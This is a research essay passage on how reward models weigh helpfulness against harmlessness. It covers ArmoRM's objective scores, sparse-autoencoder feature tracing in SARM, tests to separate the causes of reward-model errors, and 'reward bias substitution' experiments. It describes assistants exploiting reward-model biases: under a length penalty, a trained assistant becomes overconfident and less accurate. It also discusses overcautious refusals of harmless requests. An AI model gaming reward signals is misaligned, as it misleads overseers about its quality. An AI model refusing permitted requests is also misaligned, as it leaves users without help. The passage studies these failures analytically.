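Here s₁ to s₁₉ are the scores of the parts for answer y, and g₁ to g₁₉ are their weights for prompt x. Suppose helpfulness gets a weight of 0.5 and safety 0.3 for the request for a colleague's email address. If the advice leads by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety, its margin is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, so it narrowly wins. The weights appear to show the model's priorities directly.

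They do so only if each part measures what its name suggests and nothing else. If the helpfulness part also drops by 1 point when an answer is unsafe, because helpfulness and safety ratings usually went together in its training data, the unsafe answer's lead on helpfulness shrinks from 2 points to 1. The margin becomes −0.4 and the refusal wins, even though the weights are the same.

In 2026, an independent researcher tested ArmoRM's parts by checking how often each one scored the chosen answer higher in 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. The researcher then tested five of the parts on pairs from HelpSteer2, where people had rated every answer on the five qualities those parts score. The answers in each HelpSteer2 pair differed by at least 2 points out of 4 on the quality being tested and by no more than 1 point on the others.

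| Part | Agreement with choices in HH-RLHF | Agreement with its own rating in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The researcher concluded that the parts work and that HH-RLHF is unsuitable for testing them because its pairs differ in many ways at once. The low numbers have a simpler explanation. The 800 pairs were the first in the dataset, which normally loads the harmlessness subset first, so annotators had probably judged all of them on harm. The less harmful answer is often shorter and less helpful, so a part that measures verbosity correctly should disagree with the annotators more often than not.

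The HelpSteer2 results are better evidence, but they are mixed. ArmoRM clearly has a part that measures verbosity. Its helpfulness part got a third of the pairs wrong, even though people saw a large difference in helpfulness. Across 1,600 answers, the helpfulness scores also had a 0.94 correlation with the correctness scores, so the two parts hardly apply separate standards. The researcher also reports results for safety, but calls some parts "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which are not on the developers' list of 19, so the results outside these five rows may belong to parts with different names.

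A perfect result on HelpSteer2 would show that the helpfulness part of a reward model measures helpfulness when little else varies, but not how the model ranks helpfulness against other qualities. In a conflict pair, each response is better on some qualities and worse on others, so the model's preference depends on how the parts are weighted and how they overlap.

### Tracing a score to a feature

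ArmoRM's developers chose its 19 named objectives in advance and needed rated data for each. A sparse autoencoder, which Movva and colleagues applied to pairs of answers, can find features in a model's internal state without such ratings.

The weakest claim about such a feature is that the model uses it to represent something, such as whether an answer is harmful. A stronger claim is that the feature changes the score, and a stronger one still is that it determines which answer scores higher when principles conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments showed that certain neurons affect the score, but did not establish what those neurons represent.

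Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, provide evidence that ordinary language models represent much of what a reward model needs. They measured how much more often each feature was active on chosen answers than on rejected ones. They then kept the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction and trained a small network to compute a score from them. This method outperformed most conventional reward models on tests of truthfulness and safety, using about 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. It left the language model unchanged and trained less than 1% as many parameters as conventional reward models do.

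This shows that the information is available before reward training. A conventional reward model might still not use it. A feature can also separate chosen from rejected answers because it responds to their style.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, computed the score directly from the features. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama 3 network, passes its internal state through a sparse autoencoder, and adds up the feature activations, each multiplied by a learned weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above a conventional Skywork reward model of similar origin, so the readable design did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark.

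GPT-4o named the features from examples. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", is active on texts about stealing credit card details or deleting the evidence of a hack, and has a weight of −0.000877. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.000706, but its name is less convincing. One of its three printed examples proposes a discussion of equality and respect, but another just invites the user to ask further questions, a stock ending for an assistant's answer.

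To test whether a feature changes the score, Zhang and colleagues first identified the feature most closely tied to safety, using a method from *SAFER* (2025) that compares each feature's activation on chosen and rejected answers in safety data. They then multiplied that feature's weight by a constant. Scores for the right answers in RewardBench 2's safety domain rose clearly, while scores for all other answers, including the wrong answers to the same prompts, barely changed.

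This is strong evidence that the feature affects the score. It is less certain what the feature represents, because the right answers in that domain are refusals. A feature that responds to the typical wording of a refusal would give the same result as one that detects danger. Testing refusals of harmless requests would distinguish the two, since only a feature that responds to wording would raise their scores.

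Whether a feature determines the outcome of a conflict depends on the other active features. Suppose a user asks for a program that breaks into a colleague's email account, and one answer supplies it while the other refuses. The weights below are SARM's, including one for a feature that GPT-4o named "calculations and programming", but the activations are made up.

| Feature | Weight | Contribution to the program's score | Contribution to the refusal's score |
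|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 400 × weight = −0.35 | 0 |
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | 900 × weight = +0.72 | 0 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 0 | 400 × weight = +0.28 |
| Total | | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The program scores 0.09 points higher than the refusal. The model detects the harm and penalises it, and the harm feature has the largest weight of the three, but the reward for technical content outweighs the penalty. Without the programming feature, the refusal would score 0.63 points higher. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that the model prioritises harmlessness, and a test of the harm feature alone would show it working as intended.

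SARM makes this calculation exact, because only the features contribute to the score. A researcher could repeat it for every conflict pair in a dataset and count how often removing a feature changes the winner. For an existing reward model, the result would be approximate, because an autoencoder added afterwards reproduces the internal state imperfectly. When two answers have close scores, the part it fails to reproduce may determine which one wins.

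## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Knowing which feature decided a conflict doesn't explain why the reward model weighs that feature as it does. The reward for technical content that outweighed the harm penalty could come from mistaken labels, a bias towards long answers, or the base model. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change one, hold the others fixed, and measure whether the gap between the annotators and the reward model changes.

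### Six tests and what each explanation predicts

The gap in this table is the difference between the annotators' win rates and the model's on held-out conflict pairs. Each cell gives the prediction if that explanation alone accounted for the gap.

| Test | Faulty labels | Interference | Surface features | Rare conflicts | Base model | One score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people relabel the disputed conflict pairs | They side with the model | They side with the old labels | They side with the old labels | They side with the old labels | They side with the old labels | They split |
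| Larger model, same data | No change | Gap shrinks | No change | Gap shrinks if the model now recognises the rare kind | No change, or gap grows | No change |
| Different base model, same data | No change | No change | No change | Gap changes if only one base model recognises the rare kind | Gap changes | No change |
| Test pairs matched for length and format | No change | No change | Gap shrinks | No change | No change | No change |
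| More training pairs of one kind of conflict, same total | No change | Gap grows for other kinds | No change | Gap shrinks for that kind | Gap shrinks for that kind | Average moves towards that kind |
| All scores divided by one number | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | Same order, but the assistant moves closer to the annotators |

Relabelling and matching are the most informative tests, because they separate one explanation from all the others and don't require training a new reward model. If five people almost unanimously reject an old label, it was probably a mistake. If they split three to two, the sixth explanation applies to that pair. Relabelling would still miss errors that most people make, such as overlooking a danger described in technical language.

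Enlarging the model is less informative, because a smaller gap could mean either less interference or better recognition of rare conflicts. Any of these tests could reasonably use 1,000 conflict pairs. The difference between two models' win rates would then have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a change of 5 points would be detectable.

Researchers have run parts of most of these tests, though seldom on conflict pairs:

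- **Relabelling:** not yet run on conflict pairs. Wang and colleagues found that repeated human ratings often form separate, opposed groups, but they did not single out pairs in which principles conflict.
- **Larger model:** run by Tanwar and Atanasova with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and by *WorldPM* with up to 72 billion.
- **Different base model:** run by Christian and colleagues for one-word answers, but not for the priority order in conflict pairs.
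- **Matching:** run by Bharadwaj and colleagues for style, using counterfactual pairs without refusals.
- **Share of one kind:** not yet run for kinds of conflict. Bai and colleagues varied the share of all harmlessness pairs, and Movva and colleagues reversed labels without changing how common the pairs were.
- **Rescaling:** run on an AI judge in *Judging with Confidence*, which did not train an assistant on the result.

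If reward models rank values differently from their labellers mainly because they have too few parameters, the largest models should gain the most from training. In *WorldPM*, as training continued, the loss on one harmlessness test kept falling for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, levelled off at 7 billion and rose at 72 billion. But loss also rises when a model becomes overconfident, so the largest model may not have become worse at choosing between answers.

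Malik and colleagues also compared base models. They found that reward models tended to favour answers from their own base model, and this held when they grouped the reward models by the source of their training data. The training data also had an effect, since models trained on Tulu preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than models trained on Skywork data did. This confirms that the base model matters, but a reward model can prefer a familiar style without ranking values differently.

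### How the causes combine

Changing the mix of training data can affect two causes at once. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their models on four sets of adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, where the wrong answer looks better than it is. The harmlessness models scored 64% to 74% on these pairs, and the helpfulness models scored only 21% to 41%. On an easy set of ordinary pairs, however, the harmlessness models scored 18% and the helpfulness models 87%.

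Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the adversarial results as robustness against misleading answers. But a model that gave higher scores to less impressive answers would also do well on the adversarial pairs and badly on the ordinary ones. Adding harmlessness pairs may change how the model scores surface features as well as the balance between its two objectives, so a change in the gap could support either explanation.

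Some causes also do lasting harm only in combination. Imbalance between slight and grave conflicts does no lasting harm to a well-trained model that can distinguish them. In the earlier example with 10% grave conflicts, a model without that ability gave the helpful answer a margin of 0.99 in grave cases, while the annotators' choices implied a margin of −2.20. A researcher might ask how much of this 3.19 error comes from imbalance.

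If the developer first balances the two kinds of conflict, the margin falls to −0.20, which removes 37% of the error. Teaching the model to distinguish the two kinds then removes the other 63%. If the developer teaches the distinction first, that removes the whole error and balancing removes none. Imbalance therefore accounts for 37% of the error or none of it, depending on the order of the repairs. If we measure only which answer scores higher in grave cases, either repair alone is enough, so we could give either one 100% of the credit.

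Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, assigns 19% of the gap to imbalance. But if grave cases had made up 30% of the conflicts instead of 10%, the same calculation would give 11%. These percentages depend on the starting point and the convention for sharing credit, so there may be no general answer to how much of the gap each cause explains, although there is a definite answer to how far a particular repair closes the gap in a particular model.

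A base model's leanings affect a reward model most where there are few labels, as there are for a rare kind of conflict. The fourth and fifth explanations therefore often predict errors on the same pairs. A researcher could separate them by training reward models from two base models, each on two datasets of the same size, with the rare kind making up 5% of one and 30% of the other. If the common conflicts cause the errors, the reward models from both base models should wrongly apply the common ranking to the rare kind at 5%. If the base models cause them, the reward models should make different errors at 5% and rank values more similarly at 30%.

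### When removing one bias shifts the problem to another

Even a correction that removes the bias it targets can leave the cause unclear. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, examines what happens when a developer corrects one bias in a reward model and then uses that model to train an assistant. The assistant can no longer earn reward by exploiting that bias, but it may earn reward by exploiting a related one.

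A length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and reward models already tend to give hedging lower scores. An assistant that can't raise its score by writing more may therefore raise it by sounding more certain.

In the simplest repair, the developer estimates how many points the reward model adds per unit of length on a fixed test set, holding other features constant, and subtracts them:

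new score = r − g · length

Here g is the estimated number of points per unit. On the test set, the new score's reliance on length is exactly zero and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. But the features may be related differently in the new answers the assistant writes.

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results by how the assistant's true reward changes and whether any surface feature besides the target changes. True reward means what people actually want from an answer.

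| True reward | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The same repair method can also give different results depending on the test set used to estimate g, for instance on whether its labels come from humans or an AI.

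### Why a fixed test set cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the test records the true reward of every answer.

The proof uses answers with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality has true value, but the reward model adds up all three. The repair removes length from the score. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set but may be correlated in the answers the assistant writes before training.

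Assume that each feature follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. By the formula for the optimised policy, a bonus for length then also raises every feature that correlates with length, by the correlation divided by β. Removing the bonus reverses those increases. The table gives four cases with β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
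|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same reward model, repair, test answers and true rewards, so any test score must be the same in all four. The cases differ only in the answers the assistant tended to write before training, which the test set does not record. Adding more test questions or more features from the same source would not tell the cases apart.

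The definitions count any change in another surface feature, so the second and third cases in the table qualify as contamination and substitution even though confidence falls in both. This is a weakness, because a developer would probably welcome a repair that improved quality and also reduced overconfidence. The argument still holds, because confidence would rise by 0.5 instead if the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5.

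The theorem assumes that the assistant answers single prompts and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that scores and features stay within limits, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The paper uses bell curves only to make the calculation easy, and cuts them off at a large value to satisfy the limits.

The test answers must also come from a source other than the assistant's starting model. If they come from that model and β is known, a researcher can estimate the effect of training by reweighting them by exp(r/β). This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

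The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but not that they are usually uninformative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance at picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with performance in reinforcement learning. The relabelling and matching tests remain valid under the theorem because they measure only whether the reward model's choices match people's choices on given pairs. But the theorem does mean that we can't infer from those pairs alone that a repair will bring the trained assistant closer to the annotators.

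### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To show substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

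| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the assistant stated on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers as intended, but the assistant became less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Its confidence also became less reliable as a measure of whether it was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The penalty did not significantly change how often the assistant abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

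This is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that the multiple-choice test would have missed. It is weaker evidence that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether confident answers got higher scores during training, although earlier studies of reward models make that likely.

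A length penalty of 4 returned answers to about their length before training, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. A penalty of 8 made answers shorter than before training, so some of the damage may come from penalising length too much rather than from removing a bias. The accuracy of 41% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

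### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, each picking the best of 64 answers to every prompt. One correction estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On everyday requests, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, this average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation often changed sign.

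Only the correlation within prompts affects which answer scores highest, because a reward model is never used to choose between answers to different prompts. This correction made two of the five reward models pick worse answers to everyday requests. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the model's internal state. It improved the choices of four models and worsened those of one.

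The paper's survey covers 30 published repairs. Five led to a lower true reward in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retests. Another twelve were reported to produce better assistants, but too few other surface features were measured to rule out substitution. For the remaining 13, the evidence doesn't show how the repair itself changed the assistant's true reward. The reported evidence therefore doesn't show that any of the 30 succeeded by the paper's standard, though some may have.

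In an experiment relevant to helpfulness and harmlessness, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with a length penalty and found that overcautious refusals remained a problem. Their paper, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, gives examples of these refusals but doesn't compare them with those of an assistant trained without the penalty.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted Skywork training pairs to reduce a reward model's biases. The model's accuracy then fell by 44 points on an easy set of harmless requests, where it should prefer answers to refusals. They traced this to pairs in which a long, compliant answer had beaten a short refusal. The new weights gave those pairs less influence, so the model favoured refusals more. A researcher who looked only at the change in refusals might conclude that a length bias had been hiding the annotators' true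 preference for refusals, when the reweighting had removed some of the evidence that they preferred answers.

### What a better test would cost

Lamparth and colleagues propose examining the assistant's own answers with and without the repair. A developer should measure correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeat the comparison with at least two unrelated starting models. The developer should also report the spread of the reward scores, because a repair that shrinks all the scores has the same effect on training as a larger β.

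When true reward falls, testing weaker versions of the repair can help explain why. If removing half of the length bonus improves the assistant but removing all of it makes the assistant worse, the repair went too far. If no partial repair helps, length may have carried information about quality that the reward model needed.

The paper proves in a second theorem that these measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes. This is true almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in true reward and in surface features, but the measurements are hard to obtain.

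With two starting models and four random seeds, comparing assistants with and without one repair takes 16 training runs. Testing the repair at three partial strengths takes another 24. The computing cost is manageable for small models, since each experiment in the paper needed at most one GPU. Human judgement is likely to cost more. Trivia questions have correct answers, but when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, the standard is the annotators' own priority order, so they would have to judge every assistant's new answers.

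The developer also needs a list of surface features that have no value in themselves. Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as spurious if it adds no information about true reward once the other features are known. Length often does add information, so their method may treat it as valuable and not count a shift towards it as substitution. Features missing from the list can change unnoticed, so a test can show at most that the problem did not move to any feature it measured. For the conflicts discussed here, the list should include how often the assistant refuses, which only one of the 30 surveyed works tracked in its assistants' answers.
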